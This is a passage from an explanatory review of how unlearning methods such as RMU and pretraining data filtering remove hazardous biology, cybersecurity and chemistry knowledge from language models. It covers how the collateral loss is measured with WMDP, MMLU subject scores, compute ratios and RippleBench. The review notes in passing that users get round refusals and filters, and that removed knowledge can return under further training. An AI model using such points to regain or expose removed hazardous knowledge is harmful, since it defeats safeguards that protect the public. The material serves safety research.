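# Capability costs of removing hazardous knowledge from AI models by unlearning and data filtering

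## What removal means, how its cost is measured and why a cost is expected

A large language model is a computer program that predicts text, and it gets nearly all its knowledge from the documents its developers train it on. Those documents include material on pathogens, poisons and computer intrusion, so the model may learn things that would help someone make a weapon. Developers usually respond by training the model to refuse certain requests, or by adding a second program that screens questions and answers. Both measures leave the knowledge in the model, and determined users have repeatedly got round them. Removal aims to eliminate the knowledge itself, so that users cannot extract it. But dangerous subjects are closely related to useful ones, so removing knowledge of bioweapons may also weaken the model's knowledge of ordinary virology.

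Training has two main stages. In pretraining, the model processes a very large collection of documents, split into tokens (words or pieces of words), and at each position assigns a probability to every possible next token. Training then adjusts the model's weights, the millions or billions of numbers that determine its output, to make the actual next token slightly more probable. Most factual knowledge enters the weights at this stage. In fine-tuning, developers train the model further on a much smaller set of chosen examples, which teach it to answer questions, follow instructions and decline some requests.

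In pretraining data filtering, developers remove text on a chosen subject from the training data and pretrain the model on the rest. Unlearning starts with a model that has already learned the subject and changes its weights until it no longer shows that knowledge. One widely used unlearning method, RMU, pushes the model's internal activity on hazardous text towards random noise. In a hybrid approach, developers steer the hazardous knowledge into a small group of weights during pretraining and delete those weights before release.

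Every removal method requires someone to decide which knowledge to remove and which to keep. In *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) call these the forget domain and the retain domain. They judge filtering by how far performance falls on the forget domain and how well it holds up on the retain domain. Most of the unintended loss of capability should occur in adjacent knowledge, the part of the retain domain closest to the forget domain, such as general biology when the forget domain is bioweapons.

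### The benchmarks

*The WMDP Benchmark* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2024) introduced the usual test for the forget domain. The Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy, or WMDP, is a set of four-option multiple-choice questions, so guessing scores 25%. The paper reports 4,157 questions (1,520 in biology, 2,225 in cybersecurity and 412 in chemistry), but later studies generally use a trimmed set of 3,668.

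The biology questions follow the steps someone might take to develop a biological weapon. They cover past weapons and attacks, research that makes pathogens more transmissible or virulent, laboratory methods for reconstructing viruses, and ways access to pathogens might widen. The cybersecurity questions follow the stages of an attack on a computer system. About two thirds concern finding a weakness and preparing a tool to exploit it, and many require reading program code or recorded network traffic. The chemistry questions cover obtaining ingredients, synthesis, purification, transport and deployment.

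The questions do not test whether a model could help build a weapon, and Li and colleagues did not intend them to. Publishing truly dangerous questions would have helped attackers, so they wrote questions about precursors, neighbours and components of the dangerous knowledge, and experts removed anything sensitive. In their view, a model with a low score probably lacks the knowledge needed for misuse, but a model with a high score may still be harmless because it may be unable to combine what it knows into a working sequence of steps. To check whether the public questions were a good proxy, they kept back 122 biology questions that they had judged too sensitive to publish. Two models scored about as well on these as on the public biology questions, both before and after unlearning. This is fair evidence that the public questions track more hazardous knowledge in biology. The comparison did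 not test laboratory skill, and Li and colleagues report no such check for the other two subjects.

Li and colleagues sort knowledge into three levels. The lowest is general biology and general computer security, which a model should keep, and the highest is actual weapons knowledge. The middle level includes expert-level virology and the groundwork of vulnerability research. WMDP tests this middle level, on the theory that removing it also removes the level above. Removal should have a capability cost because virologists and security engineers work with this middle level every day. Li and colleagues concede that unlearning it may harm defenders as much as attackers, especially in cybersecurity. They did not attempt unlearning in chemistry because they were unsure that the safety benefit would outweigh the loss of general ability.

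For the retain domain, most studies use MMLU (Massive Multitask Language Understanding), a four-choice test of 57 school and professional subjects. Its overall average can hide a large loss in one subject. Suppose removal lowers a model's virology score from 50% to 25%, the level expected from guessing, and leaves the other 56 subjects unchanged. If every subject counts equally, the average falls by less than half a percentage point, which a reader would take for noise. Some studies also report scores on single MMLU subjects such as virology, college biology and computer security, which show such losses more clearly. Rinberg, Shilov and colleagues (2025) argue in *RippleBench* that the design itself is flawed, because the hazard questions and the general questions come from unrelated sources, nobody specifies how far apart in meaning they are, and most of the collateral damage falls on topics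 between the two that neither set tests.

### Scores, loss and compute

Raw percentages on a four-choice test understate what a model has lost, since even total ignorance earns 25%. The chance-corrected score allows for this. It gives the share of above-guessing accuracy that survives an intervention:

$(\text{accuracy after} - \text{chance}) / (\text{accuracy before} - \text{chance})$

If a model's hazard score falls from 65% to 35% on a test where chance is 25%, it goes from 40 points above chance to 10, so it keeps 25% of its above-chance accuracy. If its score on an adjacent subject falls from 60% to 55% on the same kind of test, it keeps 30 points of 35, or 86%. A drop of only five points therefore removes about a seventh of the model's above-chance accuracy on that subject.

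Correcting for chance can also make a weak result look strong. Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025) use this formula in *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, an article from the AI developer Anthropic. Filtering lowered their model's accuracy on WMDP questions from 33.7% to 30.8%, which they describe as a relative reduction of 33%. The arithmetic is right, since the model started 8.7 points above chance and lost 2.9 of them. But the model knew little about the subject before filtering, and with a starting score so close to chance, a measurement error of half a point changes the result by several percentage points, so chance-corrected scores should be reported alongside the raw accuracies.

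Multiple-choice tests are also useless for small models, which score near chance on them, so researchers who train many small models measure loss instead. Loss is the average negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to each token that actually appeared in a test document, so a lower loss is better. Perplexity is $e^{\text{loss}}$, which is in effect the number of equally likely tokens the model is choosing among. A loss of 3.0 corresponds to a perplexity of about 20, and a loss of 2.0 to about 7.4. Chen and colleagues turn perplexity into a score by subtracting the ratio of filtered to unfiltered perplexity from 2, so a perplexity 5% higher after filtering gives a score of 0.95.

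Loss has its own drawback, because equal differences in loss do not mean equal amounts of learning. Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025) point out in *Beyond Data Filtering* that lowering the loss from 10 to 9 takes far less data and computation than lowering it from 3 to 2. They therefore convert loss into training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used in training. Rathi and Radford (2026) do the same in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, and *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (2026) also presents results in this unit.

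The compute ratio is the compute an unfiltered model needs to reach the filtered model's final loss, divided by the compute used to train the filtered model. Suppose developers train one model on unfiltered data and another on filtered data, using 100 units of compute for each. The filtered model ends with a loss of 2.6 on biology articles, which the unfiltered model reached after 80 units. The compute ratio for biology is then 0.8, and its inverse, the compute slowdown, is 1.25. If the unfiltered model had matched the filtered one on hazardous text after 2 units, the ratio there would be 0.02 and the slowdown 50. Good removal gives a very low ratio on the forget domain and a ratio close to 1 everywhere else. Some results appear as a compute penalty, which is 1 minus the ratio, or 20% for biology in this example.

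Researchers train several unfiltered models of different sizes, plot loss against compute and read the ratio off the fitted line. Shilov and colleagues fit a curve of the form $\ell = \alpha C^{-\beta}$, where $\ell$ is the loss, $C$ is the compute, and $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are constants that they estimate separately for each subject. This gives a compute ratio of $(\ell_{\text{unfiltered}} / \ell_{\text{altered}})^{1/\beta}$. If $\beta$ were 0.1, a 1% higher loss would give a ratio of about 0.905, meaning that the altered model did only as well in that subject as an unfiltered model trained with about 90% of the compute. Small differences in loss can therefore represent enough compute to matter to a developer's budget. For the same reason, small errors in the curve can change the ratio considerably, especially at very low values, where it may have to be extrapolated below the smallest model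 trained. Low loss on biology articles is also only a proxy for usefulness to a biologist.

### Four sources of cost

Removal can make a model less capable because developers discard harmless data by mistake, hazardous and harmless subjects share knowledge, changes to the weights affect more than the targeted knowledge, and the procedure uses computation.

Because hazardous text is rare, even a filter that judges most documents correctly can discard many harmless ones. Suppose 1% of a collection of 1,000,000 documents, or 10,000, are hazardous, and a filter catches 95% of these but wrongly flags 5% of the rest. It removes 9,500 hazardous documents and 49,500 harmless ones. Its recall, the share of hazardous documents that it removes, is 95%. Its precision, the share of removed documents that are hazardous, is only 16% (9,500 of 59,000), even though it judges 95% of all documents correctly.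 Lowering the false-alarm rate to 1% would raise precision to 49%. If only one document in a thousand were hazardous, precision at the original error rates would fall below 2%. Real filters can do better. Shilov and colleagues cite the biology classifier from the Deep Ignorance study, which reached 44% precision at 98% recall and removed over 8% of the training data.

The filter's false alarms come mostly from text that resembles the target. If they were random, losing 5% of the harmless documents would hardly matter. But suppose the collection holds 60,000 documents of ordinary microbiology and medicine, and 40,000 of the 49,500 false alarms fall among them. The filter then removes two thirds of the documents on those subjects, while history and cookery lose almost nothing. Chen and colleagues observed this pattern when they varied the strictness of their filter, which scored each document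 for harmfulness and dropped everything above a threshold. When they set the threshold too aggressively, chemistry and biology suffered most.

Making the threshold stricter removes more hazardous text but also more useful text. Better classifiers reduce this tradeoff but don't eliminate it, partly because filtering whole documents is imprecise. A long, otherwise harmless review article can contain one dangerous paragraph. Single words can also be ambiguous without context. For example, "virus" can be a term from medicine or computer security.

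Even a perfect filter would weaken a model on subjects that depend on the removed knowledge, just as someone who has never studied cells will struggle with medicine, however many medical articles they read. Shilov and colleagues trained a small model on English Wikipedia after removing the articles classed as biology, which made up 3.7% of the text. The model did worse on medicine, chemistry and the environment, with a compute penalty of 7%, even though articles on those subjects had been kept. Shilov and colleagues expect the penalty would have been larger if the filter had caught all the biology. The model improved on culture, history and geography as if it had received 10% more compute, because the amount of training was held fixed and other articles replaced the missing biology. A test of general knowledge would therefore have recorded a gain from filtering, even though the model got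 worse at subjects close to biology. The 7% figure comes from a single model with 254 million parameters (weights), far below commercial size, so it is not a forecast for larger models.

Disturbance of the weights is mainly a problem for unlearning. The same weights in a network contribute to many subjects, so changing them to remove one can damage others. *Open Problems in Machine Unlearning for AI Safety* (Barez, Fu and colleagues, 2025) describes the crudest method, gradient ascent, which trains the model to increase its loss on hazardous text. When applied to all the weights, it also damages unrelated knowledge and can wreck the model. Newer methods therefore minimise a sum of two terms, $L_{\text{forget}} + \alpha L_{\text{retain}}$. The forget term changes the model's internal activity on hazardous text, the retain term penalises any change in that activity on harmless text, and $\alpha$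 sets the balance between them.

The retain term protects only the knowledge represented in its sample of harmless text. Li and colleagues collected harmless biology and computing texts but used general Wikipedia text instead, because removal worked better when the harmless text was clearly different from the target text. Training on harmless text too close to the target could teach the model the removed knowledge again. As a result, the retain term gave the least protection to subjects adjacent to the target, where it was most needed.

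Rinberg and colleagues distinguish avoidable side effects of unlearning from unavoidable ones. If two subjects depend on the same underlying knowledge, no method can remove one without affecting the other. But an unlearning procedure may also suppress a topic merely because it often appears alongside the target topic in the training text, and a better method might avoid this. A measured loss after unlearning may therefore reflect a flaw in the method rather than an unavoidable effect of removing the knowledge.

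The most predictable cost is computation, because the developer has to run a classifier over the entire pretraining collection. Chen and colleagues got their best results on labelled test documents from a classifier built on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a large commercial model, but it was too expensive to run on all their pretraining data, so they used a much smaller one that was nearly as accurate. Rathi and Radford report that running their classifiers took a small fraction of the compute used for pretraining. Developers also have to choose a filter before pretraining, and correcting a mistake in it may mean pretraining again. Methods that steer knowledge into removable weights can slow training. The one that Shilov and colleagues tested had a penalty of about 5% on general knowledge. Developers compete on what their models can do, and a rival that removes nothing avoids all of these costs, so the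 difference between a 1% loss and a 10% loss may determine whether any developer removes hazardous knowledge voluntarily.

### Rebuilding dangerous abilities from harmless pieces

Barez and colleagues give a reason to doubt that precision is enough, although better classifiers and gentler unlearning might make removal more precise and so reduce its capability cost. They distinguish knowledge of particular facts from capabilities, which arise when a model combines many facts, often from different fields. A developer can delete the facts in a list of hazardous documents, but the model may work them out again from the harmless knowledge it still has. Their examples are a model that reconstructs a security exploit from basic programming concepts, and one that finds another route to a chemical synthesis after losing the usual one. Showing that a model cannot reproduce the deleted text therefore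 does not show that it lacks the hazardous capability.

If they are right, removing hazardous knowledge completely means also removing the pieces it can be rebuilt from, which are ordinary chemistry, biology and programming. This implies, though Barez and colleagues do not say so, that narrow removal should do little harm to other capabilities but give weak protection, because it leaves the adjacent knowledge needed for reconstruction. Broad removal should protect better but do more harm to those capabilities. Better classifiers would not solve this problem, since they would correctly label the harmless pieces as harmless.

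Their paper is a review that argues the point without measuring it. The argument's force depends on how well the model reasons and how much of the dangerous knowledge anyone could deduce at all. Li and colleagues allowed that a model might know the parts and be unable to assemble them, but this becomes less reassuring as models improve. A competent programmer can work out a good deal about breaking software from knowing how software works, but much of experimental biology cannot be deduced from textbook principles. People had to learn in laboratories which change to a virus has which effect, or why a protocol keeps failing. On that reasoning, narrow removal should hold up better in biology than in cybersecurity, where hazardous and everyday knowledge are closest.

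The Wikipedia experiment offers a small, imperfect check on the forecast. Shilov and colleagues also trained a model without the medicine, chemistry and environment articles, in addition to the biology. This raised the compute penalty on those neighbouring subjects from 7% to 67%, but the penalty on biology itself only from 95% to 96%. Broader removal did more damage to neighbouring subjects, as forecast, but the tiny change in biology looks bad for the other half of the forecast. However, the experiment measured loss on biology articles, in a model much too small to reason its way from chemistry to anything dangerous, so it could hardly have detected reconstruction even if it were possible. WMDP has a milder form of the same weakness. Its questions mostly test knowledge, and a model that fails them after narrow removal might still reach the answer if it can work through a problem in steps.

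## Unlearning experiments scored on general benchmarks

Most published measurements of how unlearning affects a model's other capabilities follow the design of one 2024 experiment. Li and colleagues released RMU (Representation Misdirection for Unlearning) together with the WMDP questions, and used it to remove hazardous biology and cybersecurity knowledge from three open chat models. Afterward, the models scored close to chance on WMDP and lost only one or two points on MMLU. The overall MMLU score doesn't show how much the models lost in individual subjects. In ordinary virology, two of the three also fell to chance.

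### How RMU works

A language model passes text through a stack of layers. Each layer represents every token as a long list of numbers, called activations, which the next layer takes as input. RMU makes the activations on hazardous text so abnormal that later layers cannot make use of them.

The first version of the method, CUT, steered activations on hazardous text towards those of a novice in the subject. Li and colleagues found that the direction hardly mattered, and that CUT worked because it made the activations much larger. They replaced the novice direction with a random one, kept the increase in size, and renamed the method RMU.

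Training starts with two identical copies of the model. One stays frozen as a reference, and training changes the other. The developer picks a layer fairly early in the stack (the 7th in Zephyr-7B, the 15th in Yi-34B) and draws a random direction $\mathbf{u}$, a list of numbers scaled to length 1, which stays fixed from then on. On hazardous text, training minimises the forget term:

$$L_{\text{forget}} = \mathbb{E}_{x_f}\left[\frac{1}{L_f}\sum_{t \in x_f} \lVert M_{\text{updated}}(t) - c\,\mathbf{u} \rVert^2\right]$$

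Here $x_f$ is a hazardous document of $L_f$ tokens, $M_{\text{updated}}(t)$ is the changing copy's activations on token $t$ at the chosen layer, and $c$ sets the size of the target activations. The term is the average squared distance between the copy's activations and the target $c\,\mathbf{u}$. It is smallest when every token of every hazardous document produces the same meaningless activations.

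On ordinary text, training minimises the retain term:

$$L_{\text{retain}} = \mathbb{E}_{x_r}\left[\frac{1}{L_r}\sum_{t \in x_r} \lVert M_{\text{updated}}(t) - M_{\text{frozen}}(t) \rVert^2\right]$$

This is the average squared distance between the two copies' activations on a harmless document $x_r$ of $L_r$ tokens. It starts at zero, because the copies are initially identical, and grows as changes aimed at the hazardous text also alter the activations on ordinary text.

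The full loss is the weighted sum $L_{\text{forget}} + \alpha L_{\text{retain}}$. By trial, Li and colleagues found that $\alpha = 1{,}200$ and $c = 6.5$ worked for Zephyr-7B, and $\alpha = 350$ and $c = 300$ for Yi-34B. To remove two subjects at once, they alternated between biology and cybersecurity text. RMU updates only the chosen layer and the two before it, and they tried runs of 150 to 500 training steps, so it takes very little computation compared with pretraining a model again on filtered data.

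The forget term treats every token in a hazardous document alike. For biology, these documents were the research papers on which the WMDP questions were based, and a virology paper is mostly ordinary virology. Training therefore scrambles the model's activations on a sentence about how viruses enter cells as much as on one about a dangerous modification. The retain text from Wikipedia did little to counteract this.

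### The 2024 results

Li and colleagues measured general ability with MMLU and with MT-Bench, a multi-turn conversation test graded by GPT-4. Zephyr-7B and Yi-34B are open models with 7 and 34 billion parameters.

| Model | WMDP-Bio | WMDP-Cyber | MMLU | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr-7B, before | 63.7% | 44.0% | 58.1% | 7.33 |
| Zephyr-7B, after RMU | 31.2% | 28.2% | 57.1% | 7.10 |
| Yi-34B, before | 75.3% | 49.7% | 72.6% | 7.65 |
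| Yi-34B, after RMU | 30.7% | 29.0% | 70.6% | 7.59 |

After unlearning, Zephyr-7B kept 16% of its above-chance score on hazardous biology, 17% on hazardous cybersecurity and 97% on MMLU. Yi-34B kept 11%, 16% and 96%, and Mixtral-8x7B had similar results. To check whether the models still contained answers they no longer output, Li and colleagues trained a simple classifier to read the right answer from the activations. It did only slightly better than guessing, but further training on hazardous text brought back the cybersecurity knowledge.

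They also scored four MMLU subjects close to the removed material, two in biology and two in computing:

| MMLU subject | Zephyr-7B | Yi-34B | Mixtral-8x7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| College biology | 68.1% → 63.2% | 88.9% → 84.0% | 82.6% → 81.3% |
| Virology | 52.4% → 25.9% | 57.2% → 22.3% | 50.0% → 34.3% |
| College computer science | 50.0% → 49.0% | 63.0% → 57.0% | 64.0% → 67.0% |
| Computer security | 65.0% → 45.0% | 84.0% → 46.0% | 80.0% → 58.0% |

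Scores on virology and computer security fell sharply in all three models. On virology, Zephyr-7B and Yi-34B fell to chance, so they lost a larger share of their above-chance score on this harmless exam subject than on the hazard questions. Computer security scores fell somewhat less, with Zephyr-7B keeping half of its above-chance score, Yi-34B about a third and Mixtral-8x7B 60%.

The models mostly kept their scores in college biology and college computer science. MMLU has only 100 questions on college computer science, so changes of one to six points could easily be noise. Sampling error cannot explain the losses of 20 or 38 points in computer security, however. Li and colleagues concluded that RMU removes too much and called for more precise methods.

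The MMLU average hides nearly all of this. If two of the 57 subjects fall from 60% to 25%, an equally weighted average falls by only 2 × 35 / 57, or 1.2 points. In Zephyr-7B, virology and computer security lost a combined 46.5 points, which would lower an equally weighted average by 0.8 points; the reported average fell by 1.0. In Yi-34B, the two subjects would account for 1.3 of the 2.0 points lost. Most of the drop in the average therefore probably came from severe losses in these two subjects, rather than a slight loss across all of them.

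The damage was not peculiar to virology and hacking. Li and colleagues also used RMU to remove ordinary academic subjects from Zephyr-7B, each time checking a related subject that they wanted to keep:

| Subject removed | Score on removed subject | Related subject to keep | Score on related subject |
|---|---|---|---|
| Law | 56.7% → 27.8% | Jurisprudence | 71.3% → 37.0% |
| Economics | 60.2% → 27.3% | Econometrics | 45.6% → 41.2% |
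| Physics | 38.8% → 27.0% | Mathematics | 34.6% → 29.2% |

Unlearning law also caused a large loss in jurisprudence. Econometrics lost less, plausibly because its questions draw more on statistics than on economics. In mathematics, the model started less than ten points above chance and lost more than half of that margin, so the small drop in score understates the loss. The loss in a related subject seems to depend on how much of its material appears in the text used for unlearning, but three cases on one small model are weak evidence for this.

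### Three older methods

Li and colleagues compared RMU with three earlier methods on Zephyr-7B. LLMU trains the model to assign lower probability to hazardous text and to give random responses to it, with a further loss term to preserve normal behaviour. SCRUB pushes the model's predictions away from those of a frozen copy on hazardous text and keeps them close on harmless text. SSD (Selective Synaptic Dampening) shrinks weights that matter more for hazardous text than for harmless text.

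| Method | WMDP-Bio | WMDP-Cyber | MMLU | MT-Bench | Virology | Computer security |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 63.7% | 44.0% | 58.1% | 7.33 | 52.4% | 65.0% |
| LLMU | 59.5% | 39.5% | 44.7% | 1.00 | 37.4% | 53.0% |
| SCRUB | 43.8% | 39.3% | 51.2% | 1.43 | 40.3% | 62.0% |
| SSD | 50.2% | 35.0% | 40.7% | 5.48 | 38.0% | 52.0% |
| RMU | 31.2% | 28.2% | 57.1% | 7.10 | 25.9% | 45.0% |

All three older methods removed less hazardous knowledge than RMU and did more general damage. LLMU lowered the MMLU score by 13 points while lowering the hazardous biology score by only 4. The older methods preserved more knowledge of virology and computer security than RMU did, but this isn't evidence that they were more precise, because they also left far more of the hazardous knowledge in place.

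A study that reports only MMLU scores could miss a complete breakdown in a model's writing, as SCRUB's results show. Its MMLU score of 51.2% suggests a moderately weakened model, but its conversation grade of 1.43, close to the minimum of 1, means it could no longer hold a conversation. On MMLU, the software checks which of the four answer letters the model rates most probable, so the model never has to write a sentence.

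The comparison may be somewhat unfair to the older methods, although Li and colleagues did search over settings for each of them. SCRUB and SSD were designed for image classifiers. SCRUB also works badly without most of the training examples that taught the unwanted knowledge, and those examples were unavailable here.

### Methods from late 2025 and 2026

Researchers have since published many new unlearning methods, and they still run the WMDP tests for several of them on Zephyr-7B, a model from 2023. Much of this work starts from gradient ascent and tries to limit its damage to unrelated knowledge.

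Li, Wang and colleagues (2025) argue in *LLM Unlearning with LLM Beliefs* that when gradient ascent makes one answer less likely, it makes others more likely, and the model tends to give a paraphrase of the same answer instead. Their method, BS-S, samples the model's most confident answers and adds them to the material to forget.

In *Distinguishable Deletion*, Yang, Yu and colleagues (2026) measure whether the model has a confident answer. They compute its free energy from the raw scores it gives every possible next token, and low energy means the model is confident. Their method, EUA, trains the model to have high energy on hazardous text and low energy on other text. After training, the system replaces any high-energy answer with a refusal.

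A third method, from *Inference-Time Machine Unlearning via Gated Activation Redirection* (2026), redirects the model's activations as it runs and leaves the weights unchanged. Strictly speaking, this is not unlearning, because the knowledge stays in the weights and anyone who has them can run the model without the redirection.

These are the results on Zephyr-7B, including two later runs of RMU:

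| Source | Method | WMDP-Bio | WMDP-Cyber | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues | RMU | 63.7% → 31.2% | 44.0% → 28.2% | 58.1% → 57.1% |
| Li, Wang and colleagues | RMU | 64% → 29% | 45% → 27% | 58% → 55% |
| Li, Wang and colleagues | BS-S | 64% → 26% | 45% → 27% | 58% → 54% |
| Yang and colleagues | RMU | 64.6% → 25.6% | 39.2% → 28.8% | 58.5% → 49.4% |
| Yang and colleagues | EUA | 64.6% → 25.7% | 39.2% → 27.4% | 58.5% → 52.6% |
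| *Inference-Time Machine Unlearning via Gated Activation Redirection* | Redirection | not tested | 43.1% → 26.5% | 58.9% → 58.1% |

In the three RMU rows, the same method applied to the same model lowered MMLU by 1 point in one laboratory, 3 in another and 9 in a third. The drop is larger when the biology score is closer to 25%, as one would expect if the three groups had chosen different points on a single tradeoff. They may have differed in other settings too, so this is only suggestive. But if the pattern is real, removing the last five points of hazardous biology hurts MMLU much more than removing the first 30. A claim that a new method beats RMU then means little unless both methods have lowered the biology score by the same amount.

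On these figures, BS-S and EUA both bring hazardous-biology scores closer to chance, but neither has a smaller MMLU loss than Li and colleagues reported in 2024. In Yang and colleagues' study, EUA scores 3 points higher than RMU on MMLU, though each score has an error margin of about 2.5 points. The activation redirection method has the smallest loss of the newer methods, but it only had to suppress cybersecurity knowledge. There is also some evidence of progress on other models. The UUE method from *Disentangling Forgetting from Utility* (2026) achieved lower WMDP scores than RMU and slightly higher MMLU scores on both Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Yi-34B-Chat.

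Few of these studies would have detected the losses in virology and computer security. The WMDP results from Li, Wang and colleagues and from Yang and colleagues give only the overall MMLU score. *AGT^AO* (2026) is a partial exception because it reports college computer science separately after cybersecurity unlearning on Zephyr-7B. The new method left that score at 51.0%, against 50.0% before, while another method in the comparison lowered it to 15.0%. The college computer science score can reveal gross damage but miss narrower losses, since RMU left it largely intact in 2024 while lowering computer security by 20 points.

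*Hallucination-Guided Unlearning* (Zhang, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) repeated the law, economics and physics tests on Zephyr-7B with a method that suppresses selected neurons. Scores on the removed subjects fell to about 15%, well below the 25% expected from guessing. This means that the model either still distinguishes the right answers but selects others, or has become badly skewed towards certain answer letters, and neither amounts to forgetting. Even at face value, the results show that removing law lowered the jurisprudence score from 71.3% to 48.9%.

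All the models in these experiments are small or old by the standards of late 2026. The largest, Yi-34B and Mixtral-8x7B, date from 2023. Removing hazardous knowledge from a larger model might do less damage to its harmless knowledge if it stores them more separately, or more damage if it connects the two more closely. MMLU and MT-Bench also don't test the long, multi-step work that people now give to AI systems.

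### Cybersecurity and programming

Cybersecurity is a harder target for unlearning than biology. Li and colleagues thought WMDP-Bio was the more useful guide because some biological knowledge is mainly offensive. For example, a model can lose the history of bioweapons programmes without becoming much worse at designing countermeasures. To avoid harming defenders, they suggested that developers give the public the unlearned model and offer the original to approved users, such as security professionals and virologists. Developers would have to check who those users are.

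The documents that researchers use for cybersecurity unlearning also poorly match the questions that score it. *SHRED* (2026) searched the hazardous documents that Li and colleagues had released for the longer words from each correct WMDP answer. At least one word turned up for 92.9% of biology questions but only 46.1% of cybersecurity questions, and many of the matches were coincidences. Much of the knowledge that WMDP-Cyber tests therefore comes from elsewhere in the model's training. To bring the score down to chance, an unlearning method has to damage knowledge well beyond the documents it uses, and some of that knowledge will be harmless.

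Chance may also be the wrong target. In *Latent Instruction Representation Alignment* (2026), researchers read through a sample of 128 WMDP-Cyber questions and judged that 20 of them did not test dangerous knowledge. A perfectly precise method would leave a model's answers to those 20 unchanged. Their model, Gemma 2 9B, started at 58% on the whole test. If it answered the 20 harmless questions at that rate and guessed the other 108, it would score

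$$\frac{0.25 \times 108 + 0.58 \times 20}{128} \approx 30\%$$

If it answered all 20 correctly, it would score 37%, the same score the paper's own unlearning method reached. So on this model, any method that scored below about 30% would probably have removed harmless knowledge too.

The same calculation for Zephyr-7B, which started at 44%, gives a floor of about 28%. RMU's original result was 28.2%, and the newer methods in the table reached between 26.5% and 27.4%. These gaps are small, and the estimate depends on one group's reading of 128 questions, so it does not prove that the newer methods removed too much. It does mean researchers should not treat a fall from 28% to 26% as an improvement, although the usual way of ranking methods does.

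A better design would score harmless security knowledge separately. *Beyond Single-Value Metrics* (2025) does this with a benchmark called UNCD-Cyber, which includes questions on cybersecurity knowledge the model should keep. The paper tests eight unlearning methods, including RMU, on Llama-3-8B and Mistral-7B, and also uses MMLU and MT-Bench.

The largest practical worry is that unlearning will harm programming ability. Li and colleagues collected their hazardous cybersecurity text from GitHub, with search terms that included "fuzzing" (feeding a program random input to see whether it crashes), "dynamic analysis" (watching a program as it runs) and "network sniffing" (recording the traffic between computers). Attackers use the first two to find weaknesses, but programmers also use them to find bugs, and use network sniffing to work out why a connection keeps failing. Li and colleagues had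 another model rate each passage and kept only those with detailed offensive cybersecurity content, but the underlying skills are the same. If unlearning harms programming, the harm should appear first in debugging, testing and code that works close to the hardware.

Nobody appears to have published a test of whether a model still writes working code after cybersecurity unlearning. College computer science is a written exam, so it is a poor substitute for a coding test. MT-Bench includes some coding tasks, but Li and colleagues report only the overall score.

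The nearest measurement comes from *Contrastive Representation Shaping for LLM Unlearning* (2026), which tested Llama-3.2-3B on two standard sets of programming problems after it had unlearned a set of invented authors. The paper compared two versions of an unlearning method, not the model before and after unlearning. The model solved 41.5% of HumanEval problems with the newer version and 45.1% with the older one, and the two scores on the larger MBPP set were almost equal. Neither difference is distinguishable from noise. HumanEval has only 164 problems, and given the study's standard errors, a single pair of runs could not reliably detect a drop of less than about ten points. A proper test would need more problems or repeated runs, and probably some debugging tasks.

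### Chemistry

Li and colleagues did not unlearn chemistry, but they scored the models on WMDP-Chem after removing biology and cybersecurity knowledge. Zephyr-7B stayed at 45.8%, and Yi-34B fell from 58.6% to 55.4%. Unlearning hazardous biology and cybersecurity therefore leaves hazardous chemistry knowledge almost intact, and a developer who wants to remove that knowledge has to target it directly.

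The content of WMDP-Chem gives some support to their decision not to apply unlearning to chemistry. Of its 408 questions, 127 test general knowledge, which Li and colleagues define as fundamental science about the target materials and their properties, and 78 concern synthesis. Unlearning methods that lower scores on such questions could easily make a model worse at ordinary chemistry, where people have innocent reasons to know how volatile or soluble a compound is.

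Li and colleagues released hazardous text for biology and cybersecurity but none for chemistry. *On Effects of Steering Latent Representation for Large Language Model Unlearning* (2024) cites this as the reason for leaving chemistry out.

At least one later study did alter a model's weights to restrict hazardous chemistry. *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (2024) introduces TAR, a method meant to stop the knowledge from returning under further training, and applies it separately to biology, chemistry and cybersecurity in Llama-3-8B-Instruct. The researchers measured harmless ability on MMLU, leaving out the subjects related to each target. This is a sensible way to check for general damage, but it excludes the subjects in which the earlier 2024 experiment found the largest losses, so a model could lose all of its school chemistry without any effect on the reported score.

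*ICCU* (Pan and Wang, 2026) also covers chemistry but leaves the model's weights unchanged. Its system compares each question with a list of written rules and refuses any that match. With Qwen3-14B, it refused 95% of the questions in WMDP-Chem and 3.3% of those in MMLU, the equivalent of nearly two of MMLU's 57 subjects. If the refusals cluster in virology and chemistry, as one would expect from a filter that looks for similar topics, students of those subjects would encounter them often. The paper's main results do not show which questions the system refused.

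None of these studies reports how well a model does in ordinary chemistry after unlearning hazardous chemistry. Testing this would take little work, since MMLU already includes high school and college chemistry.

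## Measurements of related knowledge after unlearning

MMLU's subject scores show that unlearning hazardous biology can eliminate a model's exam-level knowledge of virology, but the test covers too few subjects near biology to show how far the loss extends. Rinberg and colleagues built RippleBench, released in December 2025 and since revised, to measure this. It sorts questions on thousands of topics by how close each topic is to the removed material. All eight unlearning methods they tested lowered accuracy on closely related topics and, to widely varying degrees, on distant ones.

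### How RippleBench works

The benchmark starts from the 1,273 biology questions in WMDP. Rinberg and colleagues used a language model, Claude Sonnet 4, to name the main topic of each question. For example, the topic of a question about how anthrax toxin is produced is *Bacillus anthracis*. After merging duplicates, they had 584 seed topics.

For each seed, their search tool ranks the articles in English Wikipedia by similarity to the seed and returns the 1,000 closest. To compare articles, it represents each one as a list of numbers, and articles on similar subjects have similar lists. An article's rank is its semantic distance from the seed, which has distance 0. Claude then extracts five to ten facts from each article and uses them to write five multiple-choice questions with four options each. This produced 352,961 different questions.

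To get the ripple curve, Rinberg and colleagues put the same questions to the model before and after unlearning. If $A$ is accuracy on a topic $c'$, the loss on that topic is

$$\Delta(c') = A_{\text{before}}(c') - A_{\text{after}}(c')$$

and the height of the curve at distance $x$ is the average of $\Delta(c')$ over all topics at that distance from a seed. If the original model answers 75% of the questions at rank 100 correctly and the unlearned model answers 68%, the curve stands at 7 points there. A good method should give a curve that is high near the seed and low far away. Rinberg and colleagues don't prescribe its shape in between, because that depends on how much neighbouring knowledge a developer is willing to lose.

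The neighbours of one seed, influenza B virus, give a sense of the scale:

| Rank | Examples |
|---|---|
| 0–10 | Influenza A virus, H3N2 |
| 10–50 | Avian influenza, viral pneumonia, coinfection |
| 50–100 | Rhinovirus, enterovirus, human metapneumovirus |
| 100–250 | Virus-like particle, positive-strand RNA virus |
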